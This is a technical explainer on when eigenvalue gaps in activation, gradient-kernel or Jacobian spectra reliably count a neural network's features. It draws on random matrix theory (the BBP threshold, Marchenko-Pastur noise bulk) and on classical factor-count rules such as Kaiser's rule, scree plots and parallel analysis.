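# When an eigenvalue gap reliably reveals how many features a neural network uses

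## What does it mean to count a network's features from eigenvalues?

An eigenvalue gap is a sharp drop in the ordered eigenvalues of a matrix. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks compute matrices from a network's activations, gradients or weights, and some of them count the eigenvalues before the drop to determine how many features the network uses. On this reading, fifty large eigenvalues followed by small ones mean fifty features. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calls the drop a "cliff" and reports one at the nth eigenvalue in small networks trained on n known features. With a reliable count, a researcher would know how much of a network remains to be explained. The count's reliability depends on which matrix is used and on what "feature" means.

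### Activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number for each input, called its activation. The d activations in a layer of d neurons together form a point in a d-dimensional activation space. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, d is 768.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a dog. Researchers have not settled on a more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property a human can understand", excludes properties that a network discovers but people do not yet understand. They leaned towards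 the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this definition is slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes of a circuit among the things researchers call features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature to be a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

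The feature count depends on whether a feature is defined as a direction in activation space, a function that assigns a value to every input, or a cause of the output. A property can be one of these without being the others. The usual linear picture connects the function to the direction. When feature i has the value fᵢ on some input, it adds fᵢ times a fixed direction wᵢ to the layer's activation vector h. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this as h = Wf.

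### From activations to a spectrum

Run n inputs through the network, record the activation vector h for each, and subtract the average vector h̄. The activation covariance is the d × d matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of neurons. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, Cv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the activations along v. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same decomposition. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

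Suppose ten neurons respond to three independent features with variances 3, 2.5 and 2. Each feature has its own direction of length one, the directions are at right angles, and every neuron adds independent noise of variance 0.01. Then

C = 3w₁w₁ᵀ + 2.5w₂w₂ᵀ + 2w₃w₃ᵀ + 0.01 I,

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues are 3.01, 2.51 and 2.01, followed by seven copies of 0.01. The spectrum falls by a factor of 201 after the third value, and three is the right answer. No single neuron has to stand for a feature here, since each direction may run across all ten. (A finite sample spreads the seven equal values into a range, so real spectra slope where this one is flat.)

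Small changes to the example can make the count unreliable. If the first feature's variance is raised to 9, the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues comes after the first, but the largest ratio still comes after the third, so plots on ordinary and logarithmic scales suggest different counts. Feature directions that aren't orthogonal also cause problems. Two features of variance 1 whose directions have cosine c between them produce, apart from noise, eigenvalues of 1 + c and 1 − c, with eigenvectors along w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂. For moderate c, the count is still correct, although neither eigenvector matches a feature. At c = 0.99, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.01, no bigger than the noise.

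### The matrices that researchers diagonalise

To diagonalise a matrix is to find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the activation covariance is a pattern of activity across neurons.

A kernel matrix is a table with a similarity score for every pair of inputs, so its eigenvector assigns one number to each input and amounts to a function on the dataset. The plainest kernel takes the inner product of two centred activation vectors, and after division by n it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), which Lin diagonalised, uses gradients instead. For a network with one output f and parameters θ₁, θ₂, … it is

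K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ).

A pair of inputs scores high when a small parameter adjustment that changes the output on one also changes it on the other. To check an eigenvector against a known feature, Lin compares it with the list of that feature's values on the same inputs.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to a layer's activations. A small step εv in activation space changes the output by about εJv. Averaging JᵀJ over many inputs gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are directions in activation space. Each eigenvalue is the average squared rate at which the output changes along its eigenvector. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) studies this matrix for ordinary functions of many variables. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) applies it between neighbouring layers of a network. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a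 neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies it to the output of a physics model and keeps a direction only if it reappears in an independent part of the data.

A layer's weight matrix W is seldom symmetric, so researchers diagonalise WᵀW. Each eigenvector of WᵀW is a direction in the layer's input, and the weights multiply the length of any input along that direction by the square root of the eigenvalue.

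### What the number might count

The eigenvalues of the activation covariance measure how much variance each direction carries, and in language models they can give an implausible feature count. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one component holds 93.3% of the variance at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and that the next holds 0.7%. In three randomly initialised copies, the top component holds between 3.8% and 4.6%. Training therefore produced a very large gap after the first eigenvalue, but it is implausible that the layer represents only one property of text. The gap also depends on how the activations are scaled. At the last layer, the model's final normalisation reduces the top component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%.

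Even when eigenvalues give a clear count of dimensions, that count may not match the number of things the network tracks. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking the joint state of all five takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each one separately takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the trained network's variance. A reader who saw only the spectrum could reasonably count ten features, even though the network was tracking five processes.

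The *directions the output depends on* can have very little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two features of a string of binary inputs: the value of one input, and whether the sum of four others was odd. The network got both right on every held-out case. In a similar network discussed in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature, the value of one input, accounts for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. When the 2024 researchers kept only the top two principal components, their network still reported the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Pushing the activations along the hard feature's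 direction flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing the other answer, so the network was using this low-variance direction. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the difference in variance, so part of the difference came from the order of training.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found something similar in GPT-2, where two of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the fourth block of layers. Keeping 256 principal components retained about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 47 to 145. The test used only sixteen held-out samples, and some of the damage may have compounded from block to block, but the discarded 0.1% clearly affected the model's predictions. None of this shows that the high-variance directions are useless.

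Features can be defined as functions on the data that the training signal singles out, in which case the relevant matrix is a gradient kernel. In the simplest theory of training, the kernel's top eigenvectors are the patterns of output across the dataset that gradient descent changes fastest. A layer's width does not cap the number of features counted this way, because the eigenvectors are patterns over the dataset, not over the neurons.

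Sparse features are properties that are absent from most inputs. A network can store more of them than a layer has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The covariance matrix of 768 neurons has 768 eigenvalues no matter how many sparse features the layer stores.

A layer of three neurons with one output is enough to pull these counts apart:

h = (10(a − b), 3c, 0.1d)  
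y = 10h₃ = d

Let a and b each equal 1 on an independent 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and let c and d be fair coin flips worth +1 or −1. The covariance eigenvalues are 9.5, 9 and 0.01, which suggests two features. The averaged Jacobian product has eigenvalues 100, 0 and 0, which suggests one feature. That feature is d, which the covariance count missed. If training can adjust only the three output weights, the gradient of y with respect to them is h itself, so the kernel has two dominant eigenfunctions, a − b and c, and the output depends on neither. (Letting other weights vary would give another kernel and perhaps another count.) Because a and b are sparse, the first neuron can store both. Reading its positive part as a and its negative part as b fails only when both are present. By a formula that Shi and colleagues derive for this arrangement, this method recovers about 95% of the variance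 of each, whereas the best linear readout recovers half. The layer therefore stores four properties of the input, but it has only two directions of high variance and one that affects y.

### The inference, step by step

The argument from a gap to a complete feature count has four steps:

1. The spectrum has a gap after its kth eigenvalue.
2. Noise did not make the gap.
3. The k directions, or functions, above the gap are features.
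4. There are no other features below it.

People often treat evidence for one step as evidence for the next. The single giant component in Pythia-160M is absent from the untrained copies, so random initialisation did not create that gap, but this doesn't show that the component represents a property of text. To show that a direction is a feature, researchers need a known feature to compare it with, or an intervention like the one on Lampinen's small network.

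The work that made eigenvalue gaps a working rule gives little support to the claim that nothing lies below the gap. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends choosing the number of directions by the largest gap because a large gap allows the subspace above it to be estimated accurately from random samples. The error from dropping the remaining directions depends on the size of their eigenvalues, not on the gap. The claim does hold in some settings. For a class of shallow networks, *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that the weight eigenvalues that stand apart correspond to the learned features, and that the network failed to learn any feature hidden among the others. That conclusion does not extend to activation variance in general, because Lampinen's network had learned its faint feature perfectly.

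Certifying that a model has been fully examined depends on this last claim. A statement such as "no feature of this model detects that it is being tested" is about all of the model's features, including those nobody has found. Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability calls for looking at a model's internals, since tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. They warn that explanations of internals are often incomplete too. An auditor with a reliable total could stop looking after finding that many features.

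Suppose the ten-neuron layer has a fourth feature, at right angles to the other three, that appears on one input in 10,000 and shifts the activations by 10 when it does. That shift is a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise, but its variance over all inputs is only 0.01. Adding the noise variance, also 0.01, gives an eigenvalue of 0.02, so the large drop still comes after the third eigenvalue. An auditor who trusted the gap would inspect only the first three directions and miss the fourth feature.

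## How strong must a feature be to stand out from noise?

The fourth feature in the ten-neuron layer has an eigenvalue of 0.02, twice the noise variance, which would distinguish it from noise in the true covariance matrix. But researchers have to estimate that matrix from a finite set of inputs, and in such an estimate the eigenvalues of pure noise can differ from one another by much more than a factor of two. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, predicts how far the noise eigenvalues spread and how much variance a feature needs for its eigenvalue to lie above them.

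### Why equal variances give unequal eigenvalues

Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew ten samples of ten independent Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, so all ten true eigenvalues were 1. The largest sample eigenvalue was 3.07, the second 1.40 and the smallest 0.003. The first is more than twice the second, so a reader looking for a gap could wrongly conclude that these data, which are pure noise, contain a feature.

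The sample eigenvalues spread out because many small errors add up. Suppose each of d variables carries independent noise of variance 1. The true covariance between any two of them is 0, but the covariance in a sample of n is typically off by about 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 samples. The matrix has roughly d² such entries, and their squared errors add up to about d²/n. This total equals the sum of the squared distances of the d sample eigenvalues from their true value of 1, so the average squared distance is about d/n. With 500 variables and 1,000 samples, that average is 0.5, and a typical eigenvalue is off by about 0.7.

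The aspect ratio, γ, is d/n, the number of variables divided by the number of samples. Adding samples to a fixed set of variables lowers γ, but increasing both in proportion leaves it unchanged. For example, the noise eigenvalues have the same spread with 5,000 variables and 10,000 samples as with 500 variables and 1,000 samples.

The top of the spread is the variance along the first principal component, the direction with the greatest variance in the sample. Along a direction fixed in advance, the variance estimated from 1,000 samples is accurate to within about 5%. But among all the directions in 500 dimensions, there is one along which the sample variance of the noise is almost three times its true variance.

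In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the shape that the histogram of noise eigenvalues approaches as d and n grow with their ratio fixed. For noise of variance σ² and γ ≤ 1, the density at λ is

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ), with edges λ± = σ²(1 ± √γ)².

The bulk runs from λ₋ to λ₊, and in the limit pure noise produces no eigenvalues outside it. With σ² = 1, it runs from 0.81 to 1.21 when γ is 0.01, and from 0 to 4 when γ is 1, as in Johnstone's table. When variables outnumber samples, d − n of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest still lie between the two edges. Sample eigenvalues also spread out when the true variances are unequal. In an example from Johnstone and Paul's 2018 review, *PCA in High Dimensions*, the true eigenvalues are evenly spaced between 5 and 25, while the sample eigenvalues run from below 1 to above 50.

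Near the upper edge, the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero like a square root, so the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues grow. A plot of the ordered noise eigenvalues therefore gets steeper towards its top end, much as a plot with a few real features would. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn that a reader could mistake this steepening for low-dimensional structure when the data have the same variance in every direction.

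The thinning also determines how much the largest noise eigenvalue moves from sample to sample. The number of eigenvalues within a small distance ε of the edge is about d·ε^(3/2), and it drops to one when ε is about d^(−2/3). The largest noise eigenvalue accordingly fluctuates on a scale of n^(−2/3), which is tighter than the n^(−1/2) of an ordinary average. Johnstone proved that its distribution, suitably centred and scaled, approaches the Tracy-Widom law, a lopsided curve with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. For noise of variance 1,

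λ₁ ≈ (1 + √γ)² + n^(−2/3) (1 + √γ)^(4/3) γ^(−1/6) T,

where T follows the Tracy-Widom law. With 500 variables and 1,000 samples, the edge is 2.91 and the factor multiplying T is 0.023. Noise alone would push the largest eigenvalue above 2.96 only about once in a hundred samples. The approximation works at surprisingly small sizes. When Johnstone simulated 10,000 noise matrices of size 5 × 5, 94.8% of the largest eigenvalues fell below the law's 95th percentile.

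### A feature as a spike

Johnstone also introduced the standard model for a few signals in noise, the spiked covariance model. Every direction carries noise of variance σ², and K directions carry something extra:

Σ = σ²I + θ₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + θ_K w_K w_Kᵀ.

Here Σ is the true covariance matrix, the directions w have length one and are at right angles to each other, and θ is the strength of a spike, meaning its variance above the noise. The ten-neuron layer fits this form, with σ² = 0.01 and strengths of 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.01. Detection depends on θ and σ² only through their ratio, so the formulas below use σ² = 1. In those units the layer's four strengths are 300, 250, 200 and 1. The theory keeps K fixed while d and n grow, so it describes a few features in many dimensions.

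Under this model, a spike produces an outlier only if

θ > √γ.

When it does, one sample eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles near

(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ),

and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and the true direction w, called the squared overlap, approaches

(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

When θ ≤ √γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, as it would with no feature present, and the squared overlap goes to zero.

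Researchers call this change the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who studied complex-valued Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2008). In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004), Baik and Silverstein proved the threshold and the outlier's position for real-valued data as well. Their proof doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, but it requires each sample to be a linear mixture of independent variables with finite fourth moments. They also showed that a single spike pulls at most one eigenvalue out of the top of the bulk.

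### Why the bulk absorbs a weak spike

With 500 variables and 1,000 samples, a feature needs a total variance of only 1.71 to be visible, even though sample variances along noise directions reach 2.91. A feature of strength 0.5 has a sample variance of about 1.5 along its own direction, so that direction ranks far below the top noise directions.

The difference arises because the sample eigenvector can differ from w. In a finite sample, the feature's values correlate by chance with the noise in all the other dimensions. Each chance covariance is about √((1 + θ)/n), and their squares add up to about γ(1 + θ). The eigenvector tilts from w towards the noise that happens to vary with the feature because the tilted direction has more sample variance, which raises the eigenvalue. To a first approximation, the increase is the sum of the squared covariances divided by the difference in variance between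 the feature's direction and a noise direction, or γ(1 + θ)/θ. This approximation equals the exact amount by which the outlier exceeds 1 + θ.

Bandeira and colleagues derive the threshold itself in a few steps:

1. Treat each sample as pure noise stretched along w. The sample covariance matrix then has the same eigenvalues as Z(I + θwwᵀ), where Z is the sample covariance of pure noise and its eigenvalues λᵢ follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.
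2. Any eigenvalue λ outside the bulk must satisfy wᵀ(λI − Z)⁻¹Zw = 1/θ.
3. The direction w has no special relation to the eigenvectors of Z, so about 1/d of its squared length lies along each one. The condition becomes (1/d) Σ λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/θ.
4. For λ beyond the edge, the left side falls steadily as λ grows. It is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/√γ.
5. A solution outside the bulk therefore exists only when 1/θ is less than 1/√γ, which means θ > √γ. Solving for λ gives the outlier's position.

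For a weak spike, 1/θ is larger than the left side can ever be, so no eigenvalue separates from the noise. The left side is bounded because noise eigenvalues are scarce near the edge. If they stayed dense up to the edge, the terms with a tiny λ − λᵢ would make the average grow without limit as λ approached it, and even the faintest spike would produce an outlier. Baik and colleagues derived the critical value through a long calculation and wrote that they had no intuitive reason for it, but the scarcity of eigenvalues near the edge comes close to being one.

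In a finite sample, a weak spike moves the largest eigenvalue very slightly. *Asymptotics of empirical eigen-structure for high dimensional sample covariance matrices* (Ding, 2017), whose results also cover noise of unequal variance, bounds the shift at roughly 1/n for a spike well below the threshold. The noise eigenvalues near the edge are about n^(−2/3) apart, so the shift is too small to stand out.

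### A case with 500 variables and 1,000 samples

Bandeira and colleagues simulated this case twice. Here γ is 0.5, the noise edge is 2.91 and the threshold is 0.71.

With a spike of strength 1.5, the true variance along w is 2.5. The formula puts the outlier at 2.5 × (1 + 0.5/1.5) = 3.33, and the simulated histogram shows one eigenvalue separate from the bulk. The squared overlap is (1 − 0.5/2.25)/(1 + 0.5/1.5) = 0.58, so the eigenvector points about 40 degrees away from the true direction. (Their preprint has γ/θ² in the denominator, which would give 0.64. The 0.58 comes from the formula that *A Guide for Sparse PCA* credits to Johnstone and Lu's *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009).) With a spike of strength 0.5, the histogram looks like that of pure noise.

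A researcher can undo the upward bias in an outlier's eigenvalue by solving the position formula for θ, which turns an observed 3.33 back into a strength of 1.5. No comparable correction exists for the eigenvector, and Bandeira and colleagues note that it is unclear how to improve the estimated direction without prior knowledge about it. A researcher who tests the feature by pushing activations along the sample eigenvector would therefore push them along a mixture of feature and noise.

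The threshold is sharp only in the limit. Above it, the outlier fluctuates on the n^(−1/2) scale. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) gives the limiting variance for real data, which works out to 2(1 + θ)²(1 − γ/θ²)/n. The outlier at 3.33 has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so it is well above the edge. A spike of strength 1 also passes the threshold, but its outlier should be at 3.00 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A test that requires an eigenvalue above 2.96, the 99th percentile for noise, would miss it in a sizable share of samples.

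Baik and Silverstein ran simulations at the same aspect ratio, with 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples, and the results were close to the theoretical limits. For spikes of strength 2 and 3 (true variances of 3 and 4), the theory predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data made only of +1s and −1s gave 3.76 and 4.67. A direction with a true variance of 0.1, far below that of the noise, produced an outlier below the bulk, at 0.044. The bias grows quickly with γ. With 2,000 variables and 1,000 samples, true variances of 3 and 4 appeared at 5.85 and 6.40.

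### How more samples lower the threshold

Rearranging θ > √(d/n) gives the number of samples that a spike of known strength requires:

n > d/θ².

Halving a spike's strength quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it. For the spike of 0.5 in 500 dimensions, which did not show up in 1,000 samples, the formulas give the following results.

| Samples | Threshold | Noise edge | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
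|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.35 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.73 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 0.94 |

At 4,000 samples the spike is detectable in principle, but the gap between it and the edge is only 0.04, too small to look like a cliff. With more samples, the outlier falls towards its true value of 1.5, while the edge falls faster, towards 1. According to Sakuma and Valeau, as d/n goes to zero, the threshold vanishes and each spike's sample eigenvalue converges to its true value.

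For a layer of 768 neurons, as in the smallest GPT-2, a spike with a tenth of the noise variance needs about 77,000 samples to stand out from the noise, and one with a hundredth needs about 7.7 million. Activations are easy to collect, so researchers can often reach these numbers. However, neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

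A rare feature can be missed even when its strength is well above the threshold. The fourth feature of the ten-neuron layer has strength 1 in units of the noise variance, and with 1,000 inputs the threshold is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. But the feature appears on only one input in 10,000, so about nine in ten samples of that size would not contain it. The limit theorems describe what happens once the sample variance along w has settled near its true value, and for a rare feature that takes far more data than the aspect ratio suggests. With 100,000 inputs the feature appears about ten times, its eigenvalue is near 0.02, and the noise edge is 0.0102. Counting the eigenvalues above the edge then gives four, the correct number, whereas the largest gap gave three.

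### Excess variance and total variance

Researchers state the threshold in terms of either a feature's excess variance θ or its total variance 1 + θ. Bandeira and colleagues and Sakuma and Valeau use the excess, so their threshold is √γ, where γ is the number of variables per sample. Johnstone and Paul, like Baik and Silverstein, use the total, so theirs is 1 + √γ. Baik and colleagues also use the total, but they define γ² as the number of samples per variable, so they write the same threshold as 1 + 1/γ. With 500 variables and 1,000 samples, a feature is detectable if its excess variance is above 0.71, or equivalently if its total variance is above 1.71. Its sample eigenvalue then lies above the noise edge of 2.91.

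These numbers are easy to confuse. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a thesis that uses outliers to compress and monitor language models, defines θ as the excess, with Σ = σ²I plus the spikes, but gives the threshold for the total, θ > σ²(1 + √γ). The correct threshold is θ > σ²√γ. By the printed formula, the spike of 1.5 should be invisible in the 500-variable case, yet it produces a sample eigenvalue of 3.33. The formula also implies that no amount of data could reveal a feature weaker than the noise variance. The error does not affect Ettori's compression method, which correctly keeps the directions whose sample eigenvalues exceed the noise edge, σ²(1 + √γ)², but it would mislead anyone who used the threshold to work out which features the method can miss.

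### Below the threshold

The BBP transition limits what the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector can reveal. Another method might do better with the same data, depending on what the feature's direction looks like.

A direction is dense when its weight is spread over all the variables in no particular pattern, for instance when every coordinate is drawn from a Gaussian or set at random to plus or minus the same value. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (Li, 2025) reviews proofs that, for a dense direction below the threshold, no test can tell the spiked data from noise with both error rates going to zero, and no estimate of the direction can stay correlated with the true one as the dimensions grow. To find such a feature, a researcher needs more data or different data.

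A test can still detect a spike below the threshold somewhat better than guessing would. A spike of strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to the total variance, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the 500-variable case, with the noise variance known to be exactly 1, that sum averages 500 under pure noise and has a standard deviation of 1. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of noise samples would flag the spike about 13% of the time. However, the test does not show where the feature is, and a small error in the assumed noise variance would outweigh the spike's effect on the sum. *Testing in High-dimensional Spiked Models* (Johnstone and Onatski, 2018) covers tests for sub-threshold spikes across several classical statistical problems.

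Sparse directions are an exception to the limit. "Sparse" here means that the direction involves only a few variables, such as five neurons out of 500, regardless of how many inputs contain the feature. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, analyse a test that computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for every possible set of k variables and takes the maximum. Restricting the search to these small sets leaves far fewer directions in which noise could produce a large eigenvalue by chance. The strength required grows like √(k log(d/k)/n), whereas an ordinary eigenvalue test needs √(d/n).

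The advantage depends on the sizes involved. For k = 5, 500 variables, 1,000 samples and error rates of 5%, Berthet and Rigollet's bounds guarantee detection only above a strength of about 1.2, which is worse than the ordinary threshold of 0.71. With 50,000 variables and the same 1,000 samples, the guarantee starts at about 1.6, well below the ordinary threshold of 7.1. The constants in these bounds are loose, so the test may detect weaker features than the bounds guarantee.

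Checking every set of k variables is also impractical, since the problem is NP-complete in general. Berthet and Rigollet offer a faster substitute that needs a somewhat stronger signal. They argue that fast methods can't do much better, because an improvement would contradict a widely held conjecture about how hard it is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Li cites a related result that, under mild assumptions, a large class of efficient algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data fail below the BBP threshold even for sparse directions. For data with many variables, Johnstone and Lu suggest choosing a basis in which the signals are likely to be sparse, discarding most of the coordinates, and then running PCA. Applying this to a network requires knowing such a basis. A feature spread across all the neurons is dense in the neuron basis, so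 the exception for sparse signals doesn't help there.

A second dataset can help too. Li gives an efficient method for combining two noisy datasets that have separate noise and whose hidden directions have a correlation of ρ. When both directions have the same strength θ, the method works if θ > √(γ/(1 + ρ²)). With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.55. At ρ = 1 it falls to 0.5, the same as doubling the sample would achieve.

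### What the outliers count

Under the spiked model, the number of eigenvalues above the noise edge estimates the number of detectable spikes, those with θ > √γ. This can be lower than the true number of spikes without any sign of it in the spectrum. The bulk may contain any number of weak spikes, although Ettori describes it as noise-like and the outliers as the structured directions.

The outlier count is much less likely to be too high than too low, provided the noise is equal and independent. Johnstone proved that if the data contain r spikes, the (r + 1)th eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in d − r dimensions. Tracy-Widom percentiles therefore control the risk of counting an extra feature, so the outlier count is a lower bound on the number of features at a chosen confidence level.

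The number of features a researcher counts depends on the sample size, because √γ does. Suppose a 500-neuron layer has five features at right angles with strengths of 3, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. By the limiting formulas, a researcher studying this same layer would count three features with 1,000 inputs, four with 4,000, and all five with 20,000.

Overlapping directions can lower the count further. In the 500-variable case, two features of strength 1 would each pass the threshold of 0.71 alone. If their directions have a cosine of 0.6, however, together they form spikes of strength 1.6 and 0.4 (1 plus and minus the cosine, as before). Only the first produces an outlier, at 3.41, so the count is one instead of two. This is a risk for features that a network represents along similar directions, but it rarely affects a few features with randomly chosen directions. Sakuma and Valeau show that random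 directions have cosines of about 1/√d, which shift the spike strengths by only about 1/d.

Real data also violate the assumption of equal noise, which can make the count too high. Johnstone analysed 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each described by 256 numbers. Three eigenvalues stood clearly apart from the rest on a plot, suggesting three features. But the fourth was 3,447, while the 99th percentile for noise on the same scale was 1,768, and the same comparison kept rejecting noise down to the twelfth. Johnstone concluded only that the remaining variances were not all equal, not that the recordings had twelve features.

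## Which rules choose the number of components, and how do they err?

Counting the eigenvalues above the noise edge requires knowing the noise variance, which is usually unknown for real data. Statisticians encountered this problem earlier in factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain test scores. Factor analysis treats each observed variable as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus its own noise, and the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. A factor corresponds to a spike in the spiked model, and its weights on the variables are called loadings. Since the 1960s, statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing the number of factors, and these rules can give very different counts on the same data.

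### A spectrum with five features

Suppose a layer of 500 neurons has noise of variance 1 and five features at right angles, with strengths of 20, 3, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Each feature's loadings are spread evenly over all the neurons, and a researcher records 1,000 inputs. The noise edge is 2.91 and the detection threshold is 0.71. The outlier formula gives eigenvalues near 21.5, 4.67, 3.33 and 2.96 for the first four features. The fifth feature's strength is below the threshold, so its eigenvalue stays in the bulk.

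The fourth eigenvalue's expected position is only 0.04 above the edge, and its standard deviation from sample to sample is about 0.05. If the usual normal approximation holds this close to the threshold, the fourth eigenvalue falls below the edge in about one sample in five.

### Kaiser's rule

Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule is to rescale every variable to variance 1, compute the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix, and keep the components with eigenvalues above 1. It rests on Louis Guttman's earlier proof that the number of eigenvalues above 1 in the *true* correlation matrix is a lower bound on the number of factors.

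The eigenvalues of a sample correlation matrix, by contrast, must add up to the number of variables, so they average 1, and noise spreads them to both sides of that average. McArdle (2016), in comments on Horn's *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, explains that about half the eigenvalues should exceed 1 even when all the variables are unrelated. His slides open with the psychologist Bill Revelle's verdict that no rule for the number of factors is best, but Kaiser's is the worst.

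In the five-feature layer, the features add 25.9 to a total noise variance of 500, so each neuron's variance is 1.052. Kaiser's cutoff of 1 on the rescaled data is therefore 1.052 on the original scale. Integrating the Marchenko-Pastur density above that point gives 40% of the bulk, or about 200 noise eigenvalues. With the four outliers, the rule keeps about 204 components. (A cutoff of 1 on the unscaled data would keep 42% of the bulk and about 214 components in all.)

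Ten times as much data barely changes this. With 10,000 inputs, the noise eigenvalues lie closer together, but about 40% of them still exceed the cutoff. The rule gives the correct count of five only with more than about 765,000 inputs, when all the noise eigenvalues fall below 1.052.

### Elbows, gaps and ratios

In Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, finds the elbow where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. The analyst has to judge where the elbow is, and a plot may have several elbows or none.

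*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) interprets the test statistically. If the noise is equal and independent, only eigenvalues beyond the noise edge look separate on the plot, so cutting at the elbow approximates cutting at that edge. The approximation is poor for features that barely clear the edge. In the five-feature layer, the fourth eigenvalue is 0.04 above the edge, but the two largest noise eigenvalues are typically about 0.05 apart, so nobody could pick out the fourth feature by eye.

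A computer can choose the gap without visual inspection by finding the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues. In the five-feature layer, the difference is 16.9 after the first eigenvalue, 1.3 after the second and 0.4 after the third, so this rule gives a count of one. Using the largest ratio instead gives the same count, because the first eigenvalue is 4.6 times the second, while the second is only 1.4 times the third.

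*Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors* (Ahn and Horenstein, 2013) gives a theoretical basis for the ratio rule. It estimates the number of factors in economic data by finding where the ratio of two adjacent eigenvalues is largest. The method assumes that the factor eigenvalues grow without bound as variables are added, while the others stay bounded. With enough variables, the ratio of the last factor eigenvalue to the first noise eigenvalue must then exceed every ratio between adjacent factor eigenvalues.

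The layer may have to be very large before the rule returns the correct count. Suppose the five-feature layer and the number of inputs grow together, while each neuron's loadings stay the same size. The strengths then grow in proportion to the number of neurons. With 5,000 neurons, the strengths are ten times larger and all five features are far above the noise. But the ratio after the first eigenvalue is still the largest (6.4, against 2.3 after the fifth), so the rule still returns one. With 50,000 neurons, the ratio after the fifth reaches 17.7 and the rule returns five.

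The assumption also excludes features that involve only a few variables, because their strength doesn't grow as unrelated variables are added. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* (2019) allows for such features and argues that estimators based on eigenvalues alone ignore useful information.

### Comparing the data with shuffled copies

In 1965 John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with what random data of the same size would produce. This corrects the fault in Kaiser's rule by replacing the fixed cutoff of 1 with one that allows for sampling noise. In Horn's example, which McArdle reproduces, 297 people had scores on 65 variables. Kaiser's rule kept 16 components, and parallel analysis kept 9.

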